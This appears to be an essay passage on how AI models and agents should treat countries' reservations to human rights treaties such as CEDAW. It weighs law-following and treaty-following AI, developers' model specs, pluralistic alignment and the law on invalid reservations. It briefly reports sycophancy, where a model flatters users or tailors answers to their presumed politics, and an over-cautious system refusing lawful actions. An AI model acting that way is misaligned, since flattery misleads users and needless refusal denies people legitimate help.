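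The evidence that reservations widen membership is weaker than Pellet's confidence suggests. He cites a 1971 study by the UN's training and research institute, which found that treaties allowing reservations had attracted proportionally more parties than treaties restricting them. But states may be more likely to ban reservations in demanding treaties, such as those on the death penalty, which would attract fewer parties anyway. Nobody knows how many of the states that joined CEDAW with reservations would have stayed out if reservations had been banned, or how many would have joined without them.

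Even if reservations persuade states to join a treaty, the benefit depends on what happens afterwards. Yahyaoui Krivenko (2016), in *Revisiting the Reservations Dialogue*, treats reservations as part of a continuing negotiation over how to reconcile universal rights with national diversity. She extends Pellet's idea of a "reservations dialogue" to more participants and wants more input from people inside each country. She also acknowledges that reservations let states limit and circumvent human rights. On her account, a model that applies only the full treaty text ignores this continuing negotiation. A model that quotes a reservation without mentioning the objections to it has the same fault, because it presents one government's position as the outcome.

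### Foreign companies and self-government

Malaysia's reservations to CEDAW exclude the paragraph on children's nationality. If an American developer instructs its model to treat that paragraph as binding on Malaysia, a few employees whom Malaysians cannot vote out override a decision of the Malaysian state. Some governments respond to dependence on foreign developers by funding their own AI models.

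*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that law is a more legitimate constraint on AI systems than developers' own values, because it comes from a public process with elections, courts and constitutional limits. The article illustrates its concern about companies building contested values into AI systems with the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. The article is about American law, but its argument seems stronger when the developer is foreign, since users have even less influence over a foreign company.

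The claim that law has the greatest legitimacy of any single source of values does not fully apply here, because it concerns law "in a republic" and many reserving states are not republics in that sense. Whether a government's reservation reflects its people's views is a separate question. The complaint about foreign rule-making is also much weaker against a developer that applies a UN treaty than against one that applies its private values, because the company did not invent the treaty text. The complaint still has some force, since the company, not Malaysia, decided to apply a clause that Malaysia had declined.

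### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues also propose building legal limits into AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out computer tasks with little supervision. A law-following agent does what its principal (the person or body it works for) wants, but refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The proposal is mainly for high-stakes settings, above all government, where officials often have immunity from lawsuits and an obedient agent would carry out abuses that a human employee might refuse or report.

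The paper contrasts law-following agents with two other designs. An intent-aligned agent does what its principal intends, so it would help a corrupt official act corruptly. A value-aligned agent also has ethical limits, but the developer usually chooses them. The paper argues for law because people broadly agree on where to find it, it is usually more precise than ethics, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

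Reservations have only some of these advantages. Their sources are authoritative because the UN keeps the official wording of every statement, but only specific reservations are precise. Reservations are weakest on settling disputes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could act on its prediction of how a court would rule, but they note that some legal questions will probably never reach one. That problem is structural for CEDAW, because many parties have opted out of its clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice.

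The paper leaves open which laws an agent should follow and suggests that requiring obedience to every law may be too burdensome. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that several scholars discussed what happens when software applies a rule every time. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and automation can give force to rules that legislators never meant anyone to apply so strictly. Under a nationality law, for example, a human registrar may find an exception for a child who would otherwise be stateless, while an agent instructed to follow the statute may not look for one.

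### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, applies the idea to international agreements. A treaty-following agent generally carries out a state's instructions but refuses any action that would breach a designated treaty the state has agreed to. The aim is to help governments trust one another. If two states deploy agents that cannot knowingly break an agreement, each has less need to send inspectors into the other's facilities.

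Their simplest version uses the model's written reasoning. Before it acts, the agent does roughly the following:

- It checks whether the goal, or any step towards it, might breach the treaty.
- It finds the relevant provision and works through the plausible interpretations.
- If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty designates.
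- It estimates how likely a breach is, and refuses if the risk is higher than the parties have agreed to accept.

The working paper focuses on new treaties that states would write for advanced AI. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the method could one day strengthen compliance with human rights treaties, but they leave existing treaties to later work. They also say little about private deployers, beyond brief suggestions such as a treaty that requires its parties to regulate companies' agents. The proposal is therefore not a worked-out plan for how a commercial chatbot should answer questions about CEDAW.

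The paper briefly discusses reservations among its open questions. It says they could produce "a fractured regime" but would not be a problem for the agents themselves as long as each one knows which version of the treaty applies to its state. In effect, the paper chooses the reserved version. This is sensible because no government would knowingly deploy an agent that held it to a clause it had refused to accept. The Cambridge workshop considered a similar risk with autonomous weapons, where an over-cautious system might refuse to engage a lawful target and endanger the soldiers relying on it.

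A general reservation like Saudi Arabia's makes it hard for a state's agent to determine which version of the treaty applies. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that states will want agents to give some weight to national interests when several interpretations are defensible. They also warn that models tend to give answers their principals want to hear. Under a general reservation, an agent with either tendency could find a defensible reason to permit almost anything.

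The paper also argues that treaties are more legitimate than the codes of private AI companies, because states negotiated and consented to them. But it ranks treaties above the codes of "single states in isolation" for the same reason, and a reservation is a unilateral statement that other parties can object to but did not negotiate. A supporter of reservations can answer that the reserving state accepted the treaty only with its reservation. Even so, consent is at least as strong a reason to follow the shared text as to follow the national exception.

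### A reservation permits and does not command

Kuwait's civil registry might run a treaty-following agent with CEDAW as its designated treaty, and an official might tell the agent to reject every application that rests only on the mother's citizenship. If Kuwait had made no reservation, the agent would refuse, because the order would breach Article 9. The reservation only removes that ground for refusing, so the agent would obey. The order comes from the official, and the rule comes from the nationality act.

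The main objection to "following" reservations is that a reservation doesn't require anyone to do anything, so nobody can violate it. According to the commission's guide, which Pellet quotes, a state making a reservation "purports to limit the obligations imposed on it by the treaty". If the reservation is valid, the state has a right not to comply with the excluded provision, but no duty to do the opposite. Kuwait could amend its nationality act to treat mothers and fathers equally without violating its reservation. Nor did the United States violate its death penalty reservation when its Supreme Court ended executions for crimes committed by minors.

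A state that reserves the right to treat women differently in nationality law is therefore not requiring chatbots to approve of that treatment. A developer that makes its model defend Kuwait's rule, or decline to criticize it, cannot claim that Kuwait's reservation required the developer to do so.

The same reasoning applies to reservations that protect freedom. The US reservation to Article 20 of the ICCPR does not require a private company to help produce speech that the article would restrict. A model's refusal to write a call to boycott a religious minority's shops may reflect a poor decision by its developer, but it does not violate the reservation.

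A defender of reservations could reply that a state's formal position deserves respect even where it imposes no obligation, and that perhaps a foreign company should not use its product to campaign against a country's own choice. This is some reason for a model not to lecture users who only asked about the law, but a weak reason for it to withhold all criticism. Other parties to CEDAW may publicly object to Kuwait's reservation while remaining in treaty relations with Kuwait. A chatbot that never criticized the reservation would defer to it more than treaty law requires governments to.

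Reservations usually protect a domestic law, and companies have to obey the law. Chung quotes scholars who describe the conditions the United States attaches to treaties as a way to fit them to existing US law, and Kuwait's reservation refers to its nationality act. A developer could therefore treat a reservation as a sign that there is a local law to follow.

But then the developer is following domestic law, and the reservation adds nothing to that law's authority. If a Kuwaiti statute made it a crime for a chatbot to criticize the nationality act, the developer would have to deal with that statute whether or not Kuwait had a reservation, and a reservation does not create such a statute where none exists. The developer still has to read the domestic law, because a reservation isn't a reliable sign of what that law requires. The US death penalty reservation, for example, outlasted the executions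 of minors that it protected.

Obeying domestic law may still be right for some systems, and O'Keefe and colleagues make a serious case for it in government. Their agents would refuse to break the law, but the proposal doesn't require them to endorse it, for example by telling a Kuwaiti mother that the rule is fair. O'Keefe and colleagues also say that law need not be the only limit on an agent's conduct.

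### The version that survives

"Following the reservation" can therefore mean reporting it or obeying the domestic law behind it, and only the first depends on the reservation itself. The case for reporting it is very strong, and supporters of the full text already accept it. The model should also report any serious dispute about whether the reservation is valid. This qualification comes from Pellet as much as from his critics, because he regards an invalid reservation as void.

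Models need to use the right sources to report reservations accurately. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis on how language models identify customary international law. The models could explain the correct method, which relies on what states do and what they believe the law requires, but in practice they drew on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit groups. A model that makes the same mistake with reservations might repeat an advocacy group's summary of Kuwait's position instead of the official wording, which is available from the UN. Newer models may do this less often, and a developer can reduce the risk by having the model look up the official record.

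A narrower version of the case applies to agents that states deploy. If such an agent refuses an order because a treaty forbids it, the agent must apply the treaty as its state accepted it, including any valid reservations. The argument from consent is strongest here, because the state is both the party to the treaty and the one acting. It is much weaker for private charities and AI companies, which are not parties to the treaty.

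If Kuwait's reservation to Article 9 is valid, the Kuwaiti registry's agent cannot refuse on the basis of that article. But even then, the company that supplied the model still has its own responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles, because the reservation limits only Kuwait's obligations.

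## The case for following the user

A developer that follows the user lets the user choose the standard, within limits that apply to everyone. A Kuwaiti mother who wants the nationality law changed could have the model argue from the full text of CEDAW, and an official could have the same model defend Kuwait's reservation. Both should get the same account of what the treaty requires, because the defensible version of this position lets users choose goals and viewpoints but not facts.

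### Why let users choose

The argument starts from the fact that people in the same country disagree about its reservations. A model can infer from a user's location in Kuwait which nationality act governs her children, but it can infer very little about whether she approves of it. In the United States, one person may value the reservation to Article 20 of the ICCPR because it protects speech, while another may think it leaves minorities exposed. Even a few dissenters are enough to make location a poor guide to what a user wants.

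Many users also aren't asking whether the model approves, such as a student who wants a translation of Niger's reservation or a lawyer who wants her notes turned into a petition. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and raising the ethics of selling tobacco first would break OpenAI's guidance. By the same logic, a Kuwaiti official who needs a paragraph explaining the reservation to the CEDAW committee should get the paragraph without a lecture.

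Supporters also object that a company that chooses the standard imposes its own morality on people who never asked for it. In the earlier Malaysian example, the complaint was that a foreign developer overrode a decision of the Malaysian state. Individual users can make a similar complaint against both rival rules. For example, a Malaysian mother who opposes her government's reservation has good reason to resent a foreign company that builds the reservation into her answers.

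### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI has written much of this argument into its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The newest version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that this version organizes the guidance around core values, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

The Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

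- Root: fixed rules in the Spec itself, which nobody can override in a conversation.
- System: rules that OpenAI sets for a particular product or group of users, such as teenagers.
- Developer: instructions from a business that builds an application on the model.
- User: requests from the person using the application, along with defaults that only an explicit instruction can change.
- Guideline: weaker defaults, such as tone, which the model can drop because of context alone.

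OpenAI (2025) explained these levels at length in an earlier version of its Model Spec, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found their order fundamentally unchanged in the new one. The business OpenAI calls a "developer" is usually a deployer, since OpenAI trained the model. In the earlier example, the Danish charity's instructions to its legal chatbot would outrank those of the woman in Amman who uses it.

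By default, the model does not have to follow instructions in documents it looks up. If it retrieves Kuwait's reservation from the UN's website, the text is evidence it can use in its answer, not an order to adopt Kuwait's view.

OpenAI's stated reason for this design is close to the argument about imposed morality. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It says that training them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The October version, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, includes a warning that a model that privately decides what someone really wants, or what society should choose, "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

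This reasoning supports a smaller role for the company's morality, but it can't remove it altogether. OpenAI wrote the root rules and chose what the model does when nobody gives an instruction. Many users will never change those defaults, and OpenAI acknowledges that defaults are powerful. The company collected views on model behaviour from over 1,000 people worldwide and revised the Model Spec in response. A worldwide sample of that size probably includes very few Kuwaitis, so it can't show what they want a model to do about Kuwait's reservation.

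The ranking also protects deployers more than users. OpenAI justified giving deployers broad latitude partly by trusting that deployers who restrict users too much will lose business in an open market. That is reasonable for shopping assistants, but nobody in Kuwait can take a nationality application to a rival civil registry. A ministry could instruct its public chatbot to present only the government's case, and the user might never see that instruction.

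### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic starts from character more than from ranked rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. They want Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives, including choices it would not make itself. On contested political and moral questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinion to itself.

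Under the two companies' documents, a user in Kuwait who asks about the nationality rule should therefore get much the same answer. The documents differ more on instructions that seem wrong. Anthropic wants Claude to have ethical values of its own, and Claude may decline work it finds seriously objectionable. A Claude model in the civil registry would have more room than an OpenAI model to consider the applicant it was about to reject. The drawback is that Anthropic's training would have shaped the values it relied on.

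Anthropic answers that worry by aiming for ethics with broad appeal, meaning conduct that "many humans across ethical traditions would recognize as nuanced, sensible, open-minded" (quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). This works well for honesty and kindness, which most traditions praise, but not for a mother's right to pass on her nationality, because many of the substantive reservations to CEDAW concern matters on which traditions disagree.

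Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* recommends basing the constitution's undefined ethical terms on human rights law, including the UDHR and the UN Guiding Principles. The terms would then depend less on Anthropic's intuitions. But this would also move Claude towards the full-text rule, and someone at Anthropic would still have to decide what the UDHR's general promise of equality implies for Kuwaiti nationality.

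### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer that wants to respect disagreement still has to decide how the model should handle it, for example when a user asks whether Kuwaiti mothers should be able to pass on their nationality. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes three options.

Overton pluralism means giving the range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that a society finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A model taking this approach might set out the equality argument behind CEDAW, Kuwait's reasons for tying nationality to the father, and the case for a narrower reform that covers only children who would otherwise be stateless.

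It is hard to decide whose agreement makes an answer reasonable. Whether a response should include a view that is common in one country and almost absent in another depends on which population the developer has in mind. Counting only Kuwaitis brings back the national standard, while counting everyone may leave out positions that matter a great deal in Kuwait.

Steerable pluralism means that the model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request. The mother gets a feminist argument and the official gets a defence of the reservation. A third user might ask how a school of Islamic jurisprudence would approach the question, and would need to name the school because the schools disagree. Steering helps only if the model presents the view as its holders would.

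Distributional pluralism means matching the spread of views in a population. If 70 percent supported the nationality rule, the model would support it in about 70 percent of its answers. This is useful for simulating a survey but a bad way to answer one person, since two sisters could ask the same question and get opposite advice by chance. In the registry it would be worse, because applicants with identical cases would get different decisions.

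The developer of a distributional model must also choose whose views to match, and that choice can prejudge the issue. Matching the views of Kuwaiti citizens leaves out the children to whom the rule has denied citizenship, while matching those of all residents includes many foreign workers whom the rule doesn't affect.

Research suggests that models do not automatically represent the range of people's views. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen et al., 2025) found that the usual post-training can make models worse at covering the range of valid answers and at matching a population's views. Training on a large collection of tasks with many acceptable answers produced better results. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2025), about 1,200 Americans judged how well eight models' answers represented their own views on contested questions. On a scale where 1 means that an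 answer represents every distinct viewpoint, the models averaged roughly 0.35 to 0.41.

Those models are a generation or more old, and an American sample reveals little about Kuwait. But the benchmark does show that an answer can look balanced to its developer even when many readers don't find their own view in it. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) also note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent guidance for writing documents like OpenAI's, and they propose some.

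For most questions about a reserved right, it is best for a model to present the range of reasonable answers by default (Overton pluralism) and to answer from a particular perspective when a user explicitly asks for it (steerable pluralism). The October 2026 Model Spec comes close to this, since under it the model should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side.

### What a user's wishes cannot settle

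The most obvious objection is that wanting a treaty to mean something does not make it so. A Kuwaiti mother may hope that Article 9 of CEDAW fully binds her government, but Kuwait has filed a reservation to it. If following the user meant agreeing with her, it would be plainly wrong for any question about what the law is.

Supporters of following the user can accept that answers must come from the treaty record and domestic law. They lose very little by doing so, because the user still decides which state to ask about, how much detail she wants and what to do with the answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the premise that Kuwait accepted the whole convention.

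Telling the mother about the reservation can also be the more faithful way to follow her wishes. Under the October 2026 Model Spec, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. If she asks for a petition that relies on Article 9, she presumably wants it to succeed. The model should warn her that the government can cite its reservation, and perhaps suggest adding the ICCPR's equality provisions, which Kuwait's reservation to CEDAW doesn't affect. If she still wants to centre a political campaign on Article 9, that is her decision, and the model should write that petition well.

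Following the user works well for moral questions only until the user asks the model to decide. A user might read a balanced answer about a rule, reply that she knows the arguments, and ask whether the rule is unjust. Following her wishes then requires the model to give a judgment, but her wishes don't determine what that judgment should be. If she names a standard, such as CEDAW's text or her own religious tradition, the model can apply it. If she doesn't, the model has to draw on values from its training or decline to answer, and either response reflects a choice the developer made.

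### Respect and flattery

Following users can also turn into telling them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Training can encourage this. The forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes the flattery of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The post is polemical, but the mechanism is easy to understand, and OpenAI did roll back an update that had made the flattery much worse.

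Reservations give a sycophantic model many opportunities to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It could praise one of Saudi Arabia's reservations to a user in Riyadh who seems proud of it and condemn the same reservation to a user in Copenhagen. Each might think the model was fair-minded, without knowing what it had told the other. The model might also have misjudged the user in Riyadh, who could have been a critic of the reservation.

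*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that users and deployers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI had already explained that truthfulness and objectivity should not drift unnoticed, and that an explicit instruction makes the change visible. An official who asks for the best defence of a reservation knows that the result is advocacy, but a user who only asks what the reservation means has no warning if the model tailors its answer to its guess about her politics.

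This is a good rule, though memory makes it harder to apply. The new Model Spec also has guidance on using past conversations to understand people's intentions and preferences. If a user has spent a month drafting speeches in favour of Kuwait's nationality law, the model can reasonably assume that the next speech should favour it too, but it should not assume that her question about Article 9 calls for a favourable reading. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a well-written rule does not show that users are getting objective answers.

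### People outside the conversation

The most serious objection is that the user is often not the person whose right is at stake. In the civil registry example, the registry gives the instructions but the result affects the applicant, so respecting the registry's autonomy does not protect hers.

The same problem can arise within a marriage, the subject of Niger's reservation on choosing a home. Suppose a husband in Niamey wants to stop his wife from renting her own flat, and asks a model to draft a letter demanding that the landlord refuse her. The letter would help him control where another adult lives, even though the request looks like ordinary drafting. An official's report defending the same restriction to the CEDAW committee is not aimed at any particular woman. Following the user therefore works best for drafting, except when the text is itself a means of acting against someone.

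Supporters could reply that the registry would apply the nationality act with or without AI. This is probably true in most cases, though perhaps not for a stateless child for whom a human registrar might have made an exception. Supporters could also point to the limits that developers set. But OpenAI's root rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, privacy and breaches of the law, and rejecting the application would be lawful in Kuwait. OpenAI's red lines, which rule out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", might protect a rejected applicant better, if they cover a nationality law.

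The October 2026 Model Spec also includes care for the people a model's work affects. This is the right consideration, but it does not settle what the model should do when care for the applicant conflicts with faithfulness to the registry. Mowshowitz points out that the five values frequently conflict, and criticizes many of the new examples as too obvious to guide the model in difficult cases. The new version also lets users explicitly override the rule on limiting side effects, but that rule would offer the applicant little protection anyway, because the registry asked for the rejection.

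A better reply is to limit the principle to the user's own affairs, where people have a strong claim to direct a model, since their claim to direct it against others is much weaker. This fits the usual reasons for valuing autonomy, and Anthropic's constitution draws a similar line when it refers to choices within a person's own life. But the limited principle does not settle the registry's case. To decide whether the rejected applicant was wronged, the developer needs a standard other than the registry's wishes, such as CEDAW's full text, the version Kuwait accepted or domestic law. Following the user was supposed to avoid the dispute over which standard applies, but that dispute returns whenever the model acts on a third party.

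Following the user is easy to defend when an agent acts for the person whose right is at stake. A Kuwaiti mother might ask an agent to complete and submit a citizenship application for her child, knowing that the registry will probably refuse it. The agent should tell her about the nationality act and then submit the form if she still wants to apply. She may need the written refusal for an appeal.

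## When a reservation is invalid, and who decides

Whichever standard a developer chooses, its model has to describe the law accurately, and a state's legal obligations often depend on whether its reservation is valid. If Kuwait's reservation to Article 9 of CEDAW is invalid, Kuwait may owe mothers the right it tried to exclude. International law has a test of validity, but usually no court has the power to apply it. Governments and treaty bodies also disagree about what happens to a state whose reservation is invalid.

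### The object and purpose test

The test comes from a dispute over the 1948 Genocide Convention, which has no clause on reservations. Some states joined with reservations and others objected, so the UN Secretary-General, who kept the list of parties, did not know whom to count. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which answered in 1951, by seven votes to five, that a state could be a party despite objections if its reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. Otherwise, the state "cannot be regarded as being a party to the Convention" (quoted in Linderfalk 2024, *Why Severability*). The Court left each party to apply the test for itself, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same reservation.

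Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties built general rules on this opinion. Under Article 19, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty permits only other kinds, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Article 20 lets other parties accept or object, and generally treats twelve months of silence as acceptance. Article 21 governs the effects of valid reservations and of objections, and Articles 22 and 23 cover withdrawal and procedure. None of the five contains a rule for a reservation that fails the Article 19 test. Linderfalk infers from the drafting history that the negotiators left the matter to whoever had to decide a case.

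CEDAW's Article 28, paragraph 2, applies the same test but does not specify who judges reservations. Under the UN convention against racial discrimination, a reservation is incompatible if two-thirds of the parties object. The ICJ relied on that rule in 2006 in a case the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Rwanda. As Augustauskaitė-Keršienė recounts, Rwanda's reservation to the dispute clause stood because fewer than two-thirds of the parties had objected. CEDAW has no such threshold, so a model cannot count objections to decide whether Kuwait's reservation is valid.

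Under the International Law Commission's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), lawyers identify a treaty's object and purpose in good faith from its terms, especially its title and preamble. CEDAW's title refers to eliminating "all forms" of discrimination against women. Read strictly, that phrase would rule out every reservation that preserves a discriminatory law, and Article 28 would permit little beyond procedural reservations. Most lawyers therefore have to ask how central the excluded right is and how much of it the reservation removes.

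General reservations tend to fail this test because the guide requires wording clear enough for others to judge the reservation's compatibility. Oman's general reservation to CEDAW probably fails because its text doesn't show which duties remain. Kuwait's reservation is precise, so its validity depends on whether equal rights over a child's nationality are essential to CEDAW. There is a good argument that they are, since a child's nationality affects much of a family's life, but the answer isn't obvious enough for a model to present it as settled.

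### Why objections achieve little

Suppose Denmark accepts Kuwait's reservation to Article 9 of CEDAW. The excluded paragraph then does not apply between the two countries. If Denmark instead objects but keeps the treaty in force with Kuwait, Article 21 of the Vienna Convention provides that the paragraph still does not apply between them to the extent of the reservation. Denmark could refuse to have any treaty relations with Kuwait under CEDAW, but this would not help Kuwaiti mothers and would release Kuwait from all its other CEDAW duties towards Denmark.

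These rules work better for trade treaties, where partners can respond to a reservation in kind. Denmark has no comparable response, since it is very unlikely to take nationality rights away from Danish mothers to put pressure on Kuwait. Under the Commission's guide, the other parties' duties also stay the same where the obligations are not reciprocal.

In *General Comment No. 24* (1994), the UN Human Rights Committee considers it unsafe to assume that a silent government finds a reservation acceptable, because governments have little legal interest in objecting. Governments object only occasionally, and when they do, they often give no clear grounds or specify no legal consequence. Augustauskaitė-Keršienė attributes much of the silence to politics, including alliances, fear of reciprocal treatment and a shortage of resources.

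Under the International Law Commission's guide, an invalid reservation is void even if no state objects, and other states cannot make it valid by accepting it. A model would therefore be wrong to tell a user that a reservation is valid because no state objected. Objections are still evidence of how other parties understand the treaty, and they can warn a reserving state that its reservation may not hold.

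### General Comment 24 and its critics

By November 1994, 46 of the ICCPR's 127 parties had made a total of 150 reservations. The UN Human Rights Committee has to examine reports from the parties, and complaints from individuals against those that accept its complaints procedure. It argued that it could do neither without knowing each state's duties, and that it therefore had to decide whether reservations were compatible with the ICCPR. It considered governments poorly suited to this task because the ICCPR is not an exchange of obligations between them.

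The Committee then addressed the gap in the Vienna Convention by stating that an unacceptable reservation will "generally be severable", so the whole Covenant applies to the state as if the reservation did not exist. It also listed reservations it considered impermissible, including those reserving a right to execute children or to permit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred. The United States had made reservations on both subjects two years earlier.

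In its short and rather sharp *Observations on General Comment No. 24* (1995), the United States argued that the Covenant's drafters had deliberately not given the Committee power to issue binding interpretations, and that the Committee could not acquire it by describing state objections as inadequate. It also denied that customary international law completely banned executing juveniles or prohibited the mere expression of hatred. It argued that rules on reservations had to be fairly liberal because one of the Covenant's main purposes was to attract as many parties as possible.

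The US government objected most strongly to severance. It called its reservations "integral parts of its consent to be bound" and warned that if any of them were ineffective, its whole ratification could be void. On this argument, a state that expressly withholds consent from a provision cannot acquire a duty under it through a legal fiction. Linderfalk cites the American, British and French replies as support for the older view that a state with an invalid reservation does not become a party.

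None of the three governments thought that every reservation was valid. France and other European states had objected to the American reservations, and in 2011 all three governments objected to Pakistan's reservations to the ICCPR. In its reply, the United States conceded that a reservation making the Covenant subject to all of a state's national law, without specifying which laws, would be neither appropriate nor lawful. Oman's reservation to CEDAW closely fits that description, although the United States was discussing the ICCPR.

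The Committee is right that it has to form a view on whether a reservation is valid in order to examine a state's report. But that does not make its view binding on the state, and the Americans had the better argument on this point. Their claim that the Vienna Convention allows only two outcomes is less convincing. They relied on its rules about acceptance and objection, under which either the rest of the treaty applies between two states or none of it does. Those rules do not cover reservations that Article 19 does not allow.

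If the Committee is right that a reservation is invalid and the US government is right that it cannot be severed, the United States may not be a party to the ICCPR. A user in Texas who asks a chatbot about the Covenant would then lose both the disputed right and the rights that the United States never reserved against. Neither side has treated this as the actual position, and the UN's records still list the United States as a party.

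### Belilos and Loizidou

The European Court of Human Rights severed a reservation before the Committee claimed the power to do so. The case began when police authorities in Lausanne fined Marlène Belilos 200 Swiss francs for taking part in an unauthorized demonstration. She complained under the fair trial article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Switzerland relied on a declaration it made when it ratified the Convention in 1974, which limited the article's guarantee in such cases to ultimate control by the judiciary.

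In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the Court looked at the declaration's effect rather than its name and treated it as a reservation. It found the reservation invalid because the wording was too general and Switzerland had not attached the brief statement of domestic law that the European Convention requires. The Court held Switzerland to the article without the reservation because Switzerland plainly regarded itself as bound by the Convention regardless. Linderfalk notes that the Swiss government had told the Court at the hearing that its ratification would stand even if the reservation was invalid.

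In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint by Titina Loizidou, a Cypriot, about the Turkish army's occupation of northern Cyprus. Turkey had accepted the authority of the European human rights institutions only for acts within its own territory, and argued that its acceptance would lapse if those limits were invalid. The Court ruled that the limits were invalid but that Turkey was still bound by its acceptance.

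According to Augustauskaitė-Keršienė, the Court reasoned that Turkey must have known from the other parties' consistent practice that its limits were probably impermissible, and had taken that risk. Other governments' objections supported the conclusion that Turkey knew. The limits were conditions on accepting jurisdiction rather than reservations to a right, but Linderfalk finds the same reasoning in cases on both.

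*Loizidou* goes further than *Belilos* because the Court kept a state bound even though the state insisted that its consent was conditional. It would be risky for a model to apply this reasoning directly to CEDAW, because the European Convention has a court whose judgments bind the parties to a case, and its rules on reservations are stricter. Linderfalk also points out that Council of Europe members must belong to the Convention, so excluding Switzerland would have put its place in the organization in doubt. Kuwait faces no similar pressure to remain in CEDAW.

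Other bodies have nevertheless followed. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee took up a complaint from Rawle Kennedy, a prisoner sentenced to death in Trinidad and Tobago, despite the country's reservation barring complaints from such prisoners. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights disregarded the same country's limits on its jurisdiction in 2001. Both bodies were deciding whether they could hear a complaint, a power that is easier to defend than a general power to rewrite what a state has accepted.

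### The compromise of 2011

The International Law Commission's 2011 guide is not binding, but it gives the most careful available answer to a question the Vienna Convention left open: what happens when a reservation is invalid. Under the guide, an invalid reservation has no legal effect, and the state that made it is a party without the reservation unless it has expressed a contrary intention or that intention is otherwise clear. The state may announce at any time that it does not intend to remain a party without the reservation, but if a treaty body finds the reservation invalid, it should do so within twelve months.

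This means that if Kuwait's reservation to Article 9 is invalid, Kuwait is presumed to owe mothers equal rights over their children's nationality. Kuwait could rebut the presumption by showing that it would not have joined CEDAW without the reservation, but it would then have to give up the treaty to avoid that obligation. The United States has probably already rebutted the presumption for the ICCPR, because in 1995 its government expressly called its reservations inseparable from its consent.

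The guide gave each side in the earlier dispute part of what it wanted. The Committee got severance as the normal result, while the governments kept the right to refuse it. The Commission also rejected the Committee's claim that states may not make reservations to treaty provisions that reflect customary law. It then divided the job of assessing reservations among three kinds of assessor:

- Other parties to the treaty can assess a reservation and should give reasons when they object.
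- Treaty bodies can assess it as part of their work. Their assessment has only the legal force of the document that contains it, but the reserving state has to consider it.
- Courts and tribunals can assess it when they have jurisdiction over a dispute. If their decisions bind the parties to the case, so does their finding on the reservation.

The UN treaty bodies have moved close to this position. Linderfalk reports that in 2007 a working group of these bodies recommended that a state whose reservation is invalid should remain a party to the treaty without the reservation, unless its contrary intention is "incontrovertibly established". The meeting of their chairpersons endorsed the recommendation. This test is harder for a state to meet than the Commission's, so the two could give different results for a state that made an ambiguous statement when it joined.

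The compromise still depends on someone finding the reservation invalid. A government that rejects the finding has little reason to announce its intention either way and can go on applying its nationality law. Lawyers can use the presumption to determine what the state owes, but a registry in Kuwait City can still refuse to issue a passport.

### Duties that a reservation does not reach

Even a valid reservation affects only the treaty it is attached to. Under the Commission's guide, a state's duties under other treaties and customary international law continue. A reservation also cannot displace a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, such as the ban on torture.

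If a user asks whether the US reservation on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment lets the United States torture prisoners, a model should answer no, because the separate ban on torture still applies. The US government accepted in 1995 that a reservation to the Covenant could not exempt a state from a peremptory norm.

Custom is less helpful where its content is unclear. In the same reply that accepted this principle, the United States denied that custom prohibited all executions of juvenile offenders at the time. A Kuwaiti mother's lawyer would first have to show that states generally recognize a customary duty to let women pass on nationality equally, and the many reservations to that paragraph would be evidence against it. A model that tells her "customary law protects you anyway" has not shown that this duty exists.

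### State practice and the case for severance

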